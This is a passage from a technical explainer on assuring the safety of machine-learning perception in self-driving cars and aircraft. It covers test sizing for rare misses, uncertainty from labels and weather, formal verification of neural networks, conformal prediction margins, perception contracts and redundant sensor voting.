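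Cappi and colleagues distinguish between a complete dataset, which covers the ODD, and a representative one, in which each parameter also follows its specified distribution. None of Hawkins's five requirements specifies how often each kind of weather should occur. For the runway data, Cappi and colleagues compared features such as the runway's position and size in the training and test images. They found few images in which the runway fills much of the picture, a possible weakness just before touchdown.

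They also followed ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation guideline still unpublished at the time, which provides for tracing in both directions, from each part of the ODD to data and from each image to a place in the ODD. The second direction is easy to neglect. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) checked its runway training set against the landing cone and found only 7,868 of 12,212 images (about 64%) inside it. The others may still help the network to learn, but they are not evidence that the set covers the ODD. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, 2026) addresses this by tightening the cone, extending the ODD to airports with several runways and labelling every image as inside the ODD or in an extended zone around it.

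## Testing whether the requirements are met

Once the requirements count encounters rather than frames, a developer can test the detector against them. If the detector misses no signs in the test, the result supports the claim that this version misses no more than a stated share of signs drawn from the same mix, because a worse detector would probably have missed at least one. The test still can't rule out that the detector will miss the next sign.

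### How many signs without a miss

Let p be the probability that the detector misses the sign in one encounter. If encounters are independent, it gets through n of them without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a detector at the limit to have only a 5% chance of such a clean run, so

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. The stop-sign example allows 5 misses in 100,000, for which the full formula gives 59,913 encounters, or about 60,000. At two signs a mile, that is 30,000 miles of driving, which a small test fleet can manage.

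The 95% confidence means that a detector at the limit would fail the test 95 times in 100. The probability that a detector that passed is good enough can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how likely the detector was to be good enough before the test.

A test that allows no misses fails if the system misses once. A plan that allows one miss needs about 95,000 encounters, and one that allows two needs about 126,000. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand, because extending a failed test until the ratio of misses to encounters looks acceptable gives less than 95% confidence.

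Detectors that exceed the requirement also often fail the test. One that misses half as many signs as allowed has a 78% chance of missing at least one in 60,000 encounters, and so failing. A detector ten times better than required still fails about one time in four. A developer who wants to pass at the first attempt therefore needs a detector far better than the requirement.

### Why frames are not trials

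Sixty thousand frames are much easier to collect than 60,000 encounters, but at about 170 frames per sign, they show only roughly 350 signs. If the detector finds all of these, the tester can claim a miss rate below 3/350, or about 850 in 100,000, which is 170 times the allowed rate.

The frames of one encounter tend to succeed or fail together. If failures in any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then m frames carry as much information about the average failure rate as

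m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 170 frames are worth two. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth nine or ten.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each software decision, rather than each camera sample, as a trial, but still call the trials' independence "only approximate, at best". For example, six successive decisions in their invented log appear to belong to one approach, during which the distance to the object shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. For a stop sign, it is safer to count the whole encounter as one trial.

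Encounters can depend on each other too. A fleet that passes each of 120 signs 500 times collects 60,000 encounters, but they provide little evidence about any other sign. Similarly, a week of driving in dry weather provides little evidence about performance in rain. The test plan should therefore limit how often each sign counts and spread the driving over places and seasons. If successive results may still be correlated, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offers a way to calculate how much confidence a failure-free run supports.

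Testers also need to record what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad examined logs that show when a classifier failed but not whether it missed something or raised a false alarm, and found that even assessors who used such logs cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. False alarms are also hard to confirm. Once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to simulate it. Stop sign detections are easier to check, since someone can go back and see whether there is a sign.

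### Kilometres between collisions

The same reasoning applies to a whole vehicle, but the numbers grow quickly. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe how an annex to ISO 21448 does this for automatic emergency braking. The hazard is that a car brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind. Analysts divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get B, the average distance between collisions. They can add a safety factor to make the criterion stricter.

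They then assume that needless braking follows a Poisson distribution, meaning that events occur one at a time, independently and at a constant average rate. The probability of driving a distance τ without any event is e^(−τ/B). Setting this to 5% gives τ = B·ln(20), again about three times B. If B were 3.85 million km, the test cars would have to cover about 11.5 million km without braking needlessly once. A hundred cars driving 500 km a day would need almost eight months.

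This criterion is strict in one respect, because most needless braking does not end in a collision. It is lenient in another, because emergency braking prevents only some of the rear-end collisions that people cause. A system that caused as many as people do would therefore do more harm than good. The analysts also have to repeat the calculation for every other hazardous behaviour.

For deaths, which are much rarer than collisions, the test distance becomes impractical. The research organisation RAND calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show a rate below about one death per 92 million miles. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests about as much road testing for cars that drive themselves in limited conditions as for today's driver assistance. The usual derivation would require far more driving than is feasible,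 so the draft's figure is a judgement about what is reasonable, and other evidence is needed as well. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways to reduce road testing and found that all of them had gaps or other serious shortcomings and none could fully replace it.

One such approach, conservative Bayesian inference, takes into account evidence that existed before the test. The assessor states only what that evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design target, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior belief consistent with that statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example in which this reduces RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million. The reduction is justified only if the assessor has good grounds for the stated confidence. Redundant sensors can also reduce the data needed, provided they fail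 independently.

### What a software update does to the evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. An engineer can sometimes show that a change to ordinary code leaves most functions unaffected. Retraining a network, however, can change its response to any image, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free encounters restarts at zero.

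Some of the evidence from earlier versions can be carried over. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in failures over time, to how often human drivers took over during 51 months of Waymo's public road tests. They recommended the models as an aid to planning tests, which seems the right use because a falling trend does not rule out a bad update. Salako and Muhammad cite other methods that count earlier driving by assuming that the new version is an improvement, but that assumption also needs evidence.

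Perception software is easier to retest than a complete vehicle. A developer can store the raw images from all 60,000 encounters and run a new network on them, because the camera would have recorded almost the same scene whichever network was running. The recordings become a weaker test, though, as engineers correct the network for the signs it missed. The developer therefore has to withhold part of the collection from the development team, like the verification images in Hawkins's example, and replace recordings the team has seen with new ones.

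### Wrong labels and unrepresentative images

All these calculations assume that the tester knows which results were failures and that the test resembles the road. Subjective logic, a way of calculating with incomplete evidence, can include doubts about both. It expresses an opinion on a claim as three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. From r successes and s failures, they follow as

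b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

The 2 acts like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If nothing favours either outcome beforehand, the expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty (b + u/2). In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a detector found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The analysts then added uncertainty because they did not know enough about the dataset's quality.

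Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, calculate the added uncertainty with an operation called trust discounting. They multiply the belief and disbelief from a test by the belief that the test's basis is sound, and assign the remainder to uncertainty.

Suppose a developer requires a recall of 98% and runs a much larger test. The network passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, so its measured recall is 99.5%. Someone checks 1,000 labels and finds 997 correct. For the claim that the images represent real operation, there is only the supplier's word, which the assessor enters as a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01. The formulas then give these results:

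| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% |
| Test results and label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% |
| Test results, label check and supplier's word | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% |

The adjusted recall of 98.76% still exceeds the 98% target, but its uncertainty of 0.015 is the same as that of a test with only about 130 results. The 95% interval around the expected value now begins at about 96.3%, so the evidence no longer shows that the network meets the target.

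More testing would hardly change this. Even an unlimited number of results with the same pass rate would leave the expected recall at 98.76%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels and the supplier. Without the discount for representativeness, the interval would begin at about 98.2% and the network would pass. The verdict therefore depends on the size of that discount, the one number nobody has measured. That is a fair objection to using the method to decide whether the network passes, but it also means the developer should spend the next month comparing the images with real driving instead of collecting more of them.

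Herd and Burton's own example, a traffic-sign classifier, should be treated with more caution. Their network recognised 470 of 480 German construction signs, a recall of 98%, with a 95% interval whose lower bound is 95.6%. They then discount this result for calibration, meaning how well the network's confidence scores match how often it is right, and recommend assuming a recall of at most 94%. The reason for this discount is unclear, because the network recognised 470 signs whether or not its confidence scores were accurate. The further discount for gaps in the dataset makes more sense, and it can be large. At 90% coverage, the lower bound is 70%. Herd and Burton acknowledge that someone still has to check whether such intervals match the real statistical uncertainty.

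A simple count helps check whether label errors matter. If 0.3% of the 40,000 labels in the larger example are wrong, there are 120 wrong labels, compared with 200 failures. In the worst case, all 120 conceal further failures and recall falls to 99.2%, which is still above 98%. If only 5 misses in 100,000 are allowed, however, the label error rate is 60 times the permitted miss rate. Testers would then have to examine every apparent miss by hand and search for unlabelled signs, which the count would otherwise omit.

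### When the average hides the rain

A test can be large, correctly labelled and representative of the road as a whole, and still mislead. These invented results are for a detector with a required recall of 98%:

| Weather | Encounters | Misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,500 | 20 | 99.8% |
| Rain | 500 | 30 | 94.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 99.5% |

The detector passes comfortably on average, although it misses about one sign in 17 in the rain. That average applies only where 5% of encounters happen in rain. In a city where 40% do, the same detector would have a recall of about 97.5% and fail the requirement.

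Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps such results apart. They divide the ODD into situations, each a combination of conditions such as rain at night. For every situation they maintain a separate opinion, called a guarantee, on whether the detector does its job there. They also maintain opinions on how often each condition occurs. Together these give an overall result, which in terms of expected values is

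overall recall = sum over all situations of (share of encounters × recall in that situation).

The overall result includes the uncertainty about each situation's share and recall. New data from the road update both. If the car estimates an 80% chance of clear weather and a 20% chance of rain, a miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in clear weather and 0.2 of a failure in rain.

In a simulated trial with eight situations and 5,000 cycles, the method recovered the failure rates that the researchers had put in. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, as they did by construction. The more informative trial used BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images. Herd and colleagues trained a current object detector, YOLOv12, and tested it on 10,000 of the images, counting each labelled person as one trial:

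| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled model gives 65.3% with almost no uncertainty, but this result doesn't show that the detector missed 17 of 22 people in fog. The overall CUBICS result has the same expected value but 21.4 times the uncertainty. The expected values agree because the situation weights come from the same images as the pooled count. They would differ if the developer used weights for a foggier region, which is where the method is most useful.

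A recall of 25% in the foggy case is not adequate, though Herd and colleagues present this as a case where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is high. If the true recall were 65%, the detector would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 tries. This assumes that the 22 people are independent samples, but they may come from a handful of pictures, perhaps of the same street. The sensible response is to avoid using the detector in fog at dawn until someone has collected more images.

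With very little data, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. The test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS still gives an expected recall of 33%, which comes entirely from the imaginary success included in the formula. The accompanying uncertainty of 0.67 is a sign that this figure shouldn't be used. Wrong weather labels do more harm. When Herd and colleagues moved results from clear days into the foggy situation, its recall rose visibly even with small amounts, which is dangerous because it makes the detector look better in fog than it is.

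The method gives all misses equal weight, as average precision does. It also never discounts old results and cannot account for situations that nobody has defined. The greatest practical difficulty is the number of situations. Even the simplified ODD of the stop-sign detector has 1,728 combinations, and demonstrating a miss rate of at most 5 in 100,000 separately for each would take more than 100 million encounters without a miss.

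The overall allowance does not require that. Suppose fog occurs in one encounter in 1,000, and the developer reserves a tenth of the allowance for it, or 5 misses in a million encounters of all kinds. The detector may then miss one sign in 200 in fog, and 600 foggy encounters without a miss are enough to show that it stays within this limit. The weighted sum does not show whether a car should be driving at all in conditions where it misses one sign in 200. A developer can also define a smaller ODD. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concerns BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

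### Evidence from simulation and synthetic images

Because foggy encounters are rare, developers generate them, either by adding haze to real pictures or by simulating the whole scene. A simulator can also oversample the difficult cases and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Each simulated miss then counts with the weight

(frequency on the road) / (frequency in the simulator).

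If half-hidden signs in fog make up one encounter in 10,000 on the road but one in two in the simulator, each simulated miss is given a weight of 1/5,000 when estimating the miss rate on the road. An error in the estimated road frequency changes this weight proportionally, so if such signs are really ten times as common, each miss should count ten times as much.

The main objection to testing with simulated images is that a network may respond to details people do not notice, so images that look realistic can still be easier or harder for it than real ones. Simulation results transfer only if the detector behaves similarly on both. Testers can check this by recording a real sign in real fog and recreating the same sign, distance and visibility in the simulator. They compare the outcomes pair by pair, because the detector could miss different signs in the real and simulated images even if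 its average recall is the same on both.

For very low miss rates, simulation saves little real-world testing once this check is included. Showing that the simulator fails to reproduce a real miss in no more than 5 of every 100,000 encounters would take about 60,000 matched encounters, enough real ones for the developer to test the detector directly.

Simulation is more useful when failure rates are a few per cent. Suppose the detector's recall in rain is about 94%, and the real and simulated outcomes differ in 2% of 500 matched pairs. The tester can measure recall in 100,000 simulated encounters and correct it by the average difference found in the pairs. The result is about as precise as a test with 1,400 real encounters, though the tester recorded only 500. Each new network needs its own check against real encounters, since it may respond differently to the same artificial haze.

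Simulation is also good at finding faults, which are quicker to confirm than simulated successes. For example, if a detector misses a simulated sign with the sun directly behind it, an engineer can test that case on a real road in one evening.

### Extrapolating from late detections

Extreme value theory is another way to estimate how often rare failures will happen. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from only a few decades of records. Applied to perception, it uses near misses to estimate the frequency of more serious events.

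For a stop sign, a suitable measure is the distance at which the tracker confirms the sign. At 50 km/h the car should have this confirmation before it is 52 metres away. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters the tracker confirms every sign in time, but in 100 cases only after the car has passed the 60-metre mark. The theory describes how far beyond a sufficiently extreme mark such cases extend. The probability that the car travels more than y metres past it before the confirmation is approximately

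(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the expression becomes e^(−y/σ).

If the data give ξ = 0 and σ = 1.5 metres, about 0.5% of the late cases would extend the full 8 metres, from 60 to 52. Since late cases make up 1% of encounters, that is 4.8 in 100,000 encounters, which just meets the allowance. This estimate needs a sixth of the encounters that a direct test does. But with the same σ and ξ = 0.2, the estimate would be 27 in 100,000, more than five times the allowance. With 100 late cases, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so testers could barely distinguish a detector that passes from one that clearly fails. They can repeat the calculation with the mark at 62 or 58 metres and distrust the result if ξ changes much.

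A more basic objection is that the network may not recognise some signs at any distance. It may miss a badly faded sign completely, and late confirmations of other signs cannot be used to estimate how common such signs are. The extrapolation is therefore defensible for lateness caused by gradual effects such as haze or dirt, but complete misses need to be counted separately, which still requires the 60,000 encounters.

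## What can be proved about a perception network

Even a large test covers only a sample of encounters, whereas a proof covers every case in a stated set. Nobody can define the set of all images that contain a stop sign, so researchers prove narrower statements. They can show that limited changes to one image do not change the network's output, that a detected box enlarged by a margin contains the whole object in a stated share of cases, or that a vehicle stays safe as long as its perception error stays below a limit.

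### Certificates for a single image

Robustness verification starts from one image, x₀, and a limit ε on how much each pixel value may change. A certificate is a proof of this statement:

for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i, the score for "stop sign" is higher than the score for any other label.

Testing cannot prove how a perception network behaves under every small change to an image. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and even if each value could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be 3¹²²⁸⁸ images to test. Verifiers therefore calculate with ranges of values instead of testing images one at a time.

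A tiny network is enough to show the method. Its only input, x, is the change in one pixel's brightness and can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Two neurons process it, and each outputs zero when its input is negative:

h₁ = max(0, 2x), h₂ = max(0, x).

The output, y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25, is the stop-sign label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The verifier has to show that y is always positive.

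The simplest form of bound propagation passes ranges through the network. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y is at least 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75. This bound proves nothing because it combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1, which never occur together.

Better verifiers keep track of how each neuron depends on x by enclosing it between straight lines. The line (x + 1)/2 never falls below h₂, and a line 2αx never rises above h₁ for any α between 0 and 1. Putting both into the output gives

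y ≥ 2αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.25 = (2α − 0.5)x − 0.25.

With α = 0.25, the term in x disappears and the lower bound improves to −0.25, which is still not enough.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem at x = 0, where both neurons switch on. Below zero, both neurons output 0, so y = 0.25. Above zero, y = 2x − x + 0.25, which is also at least 0.25. The lead y is positive in both halves, so the label cannot change. In a real network, thousands of neurons may be undecided, and k of them can require up to 2ᵏ branches. A verifier may therefore run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

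α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won this year's international competition, combines these steps and runs them on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. A year earlier there were eight teams and 25 sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but almost a third of those problems concerned small networks that classify sentences. Its results on problems closer to perception and flight vary widely:

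| Network | Size | Property | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Correct advice over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 139 of 186 | 47 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still reports the object | 66 of 72 | 0 |
| German traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, 30 to 64 pixels wide | Label stays the same | 0 of 45 | 36 |
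| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million parameters | Label stays the same when between one pixel and all of them change | 18 of 18 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters, 32 × 56 pixels | Label stays the same when the camera moves slightly | 93 of 100 | 6 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since the largest network in the table was verified without difficulty. The scope of the property matters more. The collision-avoidance network receives five physical quantities, so a proof can cover a whole region of flight conditions. For a network that receives an image, each proof covers only that image and others close to it.

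The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for the stop-sign example. These networks, whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1 to save computing power, label up to 96% of German test images correctly. But no tool proved any case, and each of the 36 counterexamples is an actual image that changes the network's answer. The problems use only three pictures per network, so they don't show how common such weaknesses are.

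The property proved for the detector is weaker than the safety requirements, although the result looks better. It requires only that one of the network's 845 candidate boxes keep reporting the object, and the network may also report any number of false objects. The result covers camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a car at 50 km/h moves nearly half a metre between frames.

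Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate on unaltered images. Ladner and colleagues include classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories. One of them, trained for changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, is right on 83.5% of unaltered images and provably right throughout the permitted range on 66.0%. For another with the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. A stop-sign detector with a similar loss of accuracy would miss more signs in clear weather.

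A certificate shows that the network's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. For example, the network may robustly mistake a stop sign for an advertising board. The proof also usually treats the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that borderline cases can depend on how the software executes the network. Anyone who relies on a certificate therefore assumes that the car's computer reproduces the calculation closely enough, and also that the verifier, which may itself need qualification, has no faults.

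### Haze instead of pixel noise

Limits on individual pixels suit sensor noise and some kinds of tampering. Weather is different because it changes every pixel, often by a lot, but in a regular way. A simple model of haze mixes each pixel value x with the colour of the haze, c:

x′ = (1 − h)x + hc,

where h runs from 0 for clear air to 1 for complete whiteness. At h = 0.5, white haze turns a black pixel mid-grey, a change of half the brightness scale. A pixel limit wide enough to allow this would be useless, because every image would then be within reach of the same uniform grey picture. The network would have to find a stop sign in that picture when the starting point was a stop sign, and none when it was an empty road.

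In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) therefore describe the change itself. For haze, only one number, h, varies instead of thousands, and the verifier has to cover its values only up to a limit. Their method also handles blur and contrast, but they relied on testing for those.

Hawkins used DeepCert to obtain the fog result for the stop-sign detector, a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. DeepCert can also produce proofs, but this result is evidence from tests. The score summarises performance on a set of images at chosen haze levels, whereas a proof would cover every level up to the limit for a single image. Paterson and colleagues designed the method for classifiers, and a detector must also put the box in the right place. A formal counterpart to Hawkins's result would be the share of verification images for which the network is proved to find the sign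 at every haze level from 0 to 0.5.

To use that 0.5 in a description of operating conditions, engineers have to convert it into a visibility. In uniform fog, the haze in front of an object at distance d is approximately

h = 1 − e^(−3d/V),

where V is the visibility as meteorologists define it. For a sign 80 metres away, a level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. At a visibility of 100 metres, the level would be 0.91, far beyond the tested range. If Hawkins's "high" fog means anything like that, the result does not cover it. The simple model also spreads the same haze over the whole picture, whereas real fog hides a distant sign more than the road in front of the bonnet.

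Developers can also describe realistic changes with a second network that generates images. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, the generator produces an image of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and four more numbers control the surroundings. The verifier has to prove that the perception network's estimate of the distance stays close to the true one. α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover fog that the generator never learned to produce.

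### Margins with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction works with any trained detector and doesn't examine its inner workings. The developer collects calibration images that were not used in training and gives each one a score. For a detected box, a suitable score is the largest number of pixels by which the true object extends past any side of the box.

Suppose there are n calibration scores and the next image will add one more. The method assumes that the n + 1 images are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score with a probability of at least k/(n + 1). For a permitted error rate α, the developer chooses

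k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 999 calibration images and an error rate of 1%, k is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. If the 990th smallest score is 14 pixels, the system moves all four sides of every detected box outwards by 14 pixels. The enlarged box then contains the whole object with a probability of at least 99%.

That probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. With 999 independent images, the margin from one set typically gives a probability between 98.3% and 99.5%. Very low error rates need many images. For 5 errors in 100,000, the developer needs at least 19,999, and the margin is then the largest error among them. This is fewer than the 60,000 encounters a direct test needs, because the method doesn't provide 95% confidence that this particular margin is wide enough. As in testing, each image should show a different sign. The method doesn't help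 when the detector misses a sign completely, because there is no box to enlarge.

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to two runway detectors in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. In the landing system they consider, software crops the image to the detected box, looks for the runway's corners inside it and calculates the aircraft's position from them, so a box that cuts off a corner can make the calculated position wrong. One detector, YOLOv5, had a mean average precision of 96.9% by the usual overlap test, but only 0.8% when a detection also had to contain the entire runway.

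They calculated a separate margin for each side and allowed each a quarter of the total error rate, which kept the combined rate within the total. With 999 images and a total of 1%, for example, this would mean using the 998th smallest score for each side. For a total error rate of 30%, the average margins were between 7 and 12 pixels, on boxes about 190 to 200 pixels across. Between 74% and 77% of the enlarged boxes contained the runway, compared with the guaranteed 70%. YOLOv5's stricter score rose to as much as 56.9%.

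This demonstrates the method, but a landing system cannot work with boxes that cut off part of the runway nearly one time in four. Lowering that error rate requires wider margins, but a box that is too large makes the corners harder to locate precisely. The test set also mixed real and computer-generated pictures, so the measured rate applies to that mixture, whereas an aircraft in service encounters only real runways.

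Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on calibration images that match the conditions of use. The derivation relies on a new image's score being equally likely to take any rank. If the image comes from a foggier region or a different camera, the score is more likely to rank high.

Even with a perfect match, average coverage can hide failures in fog, just as average recall can. If 2% of the images are foggy, a margin that always works in clear weather can fail in half of the foggy images and still meet its 99% target. The developer can calibrate fog separately, which takes at least 99 foggy images for an error rate of 1%, but the car then has to recognise fog to choose the right margin.

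### From perception errors to the path of the aircraft

A perception contract connects the network's errors to the safety of the vehicle, which a certificate or a margin does not establish. It limits the perception error to an amount the controller can provably tolerate, and tests then measure how often the network stays within that limit. The requirement to confirm a stop sign before the car is 52 metres away has this form, since a braking calculation supplies the limit and test encounters show how often the car meets it.

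A simplified taxiing aircraft shows how to derive such a limit. Let y be its distance from the centre line in metres. The network reports y + e, where e is its error, and at each step the controller steers back half the reported distance. Wind moves the aircraft by w, which is at most 1 metre either way:

y_next = y − 0.5(y + e) + w.

If the aircraft starts a step within 5 metres of the line, it ends the step at most 2.5 + 0.5|e| + 1 metres away. It therefore stays within 5 metres if the error |e| never exceeds 3 metres. This proof needs no assumption about how the errors at different steps are related, but it assumes that the equation describes the aircraft correctly.

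The other half of the argument is statistical. If each estimate breaks the limit with a probability of at most p, a run of T steps contains a violation with a probability of at most T·p, even if violations cluster. If each run has 200 steps and at most one run in 1,000 may contain a violation, p can be at most 5 in a million. Showing this directly would take about 600,000 independent images without a violation. The calculation is pessimistic, because the controller can often correct the effect of one bad estimate at the next step.

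Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues took such recovery into account in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The researchers divided positions and headings into discrete classes and used image data to estimate how likely the network is to mistake each class for each of the others.

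They then modelled the system as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. In each step, the network outputs a class with its estimated probability, the controller steers accordingly, and the aircraft reaches a new state. Repeating this gives the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway during a run. Because the model doesn't represent pixels, the method can handle a network too large for the verifiers described above.

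The weak assumption is that errors depend only on the aircraft's current position and heading. If errors cluster in poor light, as missed detections of a stop sign do, the aircraft can leave the taxiway far more often than the model predicts.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and building a separate error model for each. It analyses 20 steps in each light and combines the results to cover a run in which the light changes. Splitting the images this way removes the dependence that comes from brightness, but a dirty lens or worn paint on the centre line can still cause a series of errors. The paper's second case is a simulated race car. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extended contracts from taxiing to automatic landing by camera.

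Another approach attaches an image generator to the taxiing controller. The combined network takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for changes in the surroundings as inputs, so a verifier can examine whole ranges of positions. In the 2026 competition, tools had to show that the network's output stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula, which can replace the network in a closed-loop analysis. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. These proofs have no error rate, but they depend on how well the generator reproduces what the camera would see. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, a 2025 paper, aims to combine proofs about such models with checks of the models against reality.

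## Redundant sensors and verified fallback channels

A detector that misses 1 stop sign in 1,000 misses 20 times as many as the allowed 5 in 100,000. The car can still meet the allowance if it combines several such detectors and they rarely miss the same sign. Engineers call a sensor and the software that interprets its output a channel.

### Two votes out of three

Suppose, as an illustration, that each of three channels misses 1 encounter in 1,000 and that the car acts when at least two channels report the object. It then misses the object only if two or three channels miss it in the same encounter. If q is the miss rate of one channel and the misses are independent, the probability is

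3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³,

or about 3 in a million.

If 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects all three at once, these shared misses occur in 0.05 × 0.001 = 5 in 100,000 encounters, and voting can't remove them. The other misses, at 0.00095 per channel, add 0.27 in 100,000. The total is about 5.3 in 100,000, just above the allowance and almost 18 times the result for independent channels. A fourth channel with the same weakness would not help, but reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 4% would lower the total to 4.3 in 100,000.

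The voting rule also determines how often the car brakes unnecessarily. The next table assumes independent channels that each miss 1 in 1,000 real objects and report a false object at 1 in 1,000 harmless places.

| Reports needed before the car brakes | Missed objects | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| Two of three | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
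| All three | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Only two-out-of-three voting reduces both missed objects and needless braking compared with a single channel. When two channels disagree there is no majority, so the designer has to choose which of the two errors to reduce. Electronics360, a trade publication, describes a two-channel design in which a camera-only system and a system using radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) model the surroundings separately. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an object, it misses fewer objects but brakes needlessly about twice as often as with one channel.

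The voting scheme works better for obstacles than for signs, because radar can't read a stop sign. One of the three votes on signs would have to come from another source, such as a map.

### Why different sensors miss the same object

Cameras, lidar and radar work on different physical principles, so they share fewer causes of failure. Darkness, for example, handicaps a camera but not a lidar. But fog weakens both camera images and lidar pulses, so a vote among the three sensors can lose two inputs at once. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, Werling, Faller, Betz and Straub add that radar and lidar software both sometimes fail to separate stationary objects from the background, so both may miss a stopped car.

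Training can also introduce shared causes of failure. In BMW's example, engineers train each channel on separately collected data and check the training tools for errors. But if none of the datasets includes an overturned truck, all three channels may still fail to recognise one.

A shared cause can make redundancy less effective without making every channel fail at once. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen in fog, where each of three channels misses 5% of objects, and that each misses about 1 in 2,000 elsewhere. Each channel's overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000. Even if the channels fail independently of each other within the fog, two-out-of-three voting misses 0.7% of foggy encounters, which alone adds about 7 misses per 100,000 encounters overall. The car exceeds its allowance because all three channels get worse in fog.

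### Estimating how often channels fail together

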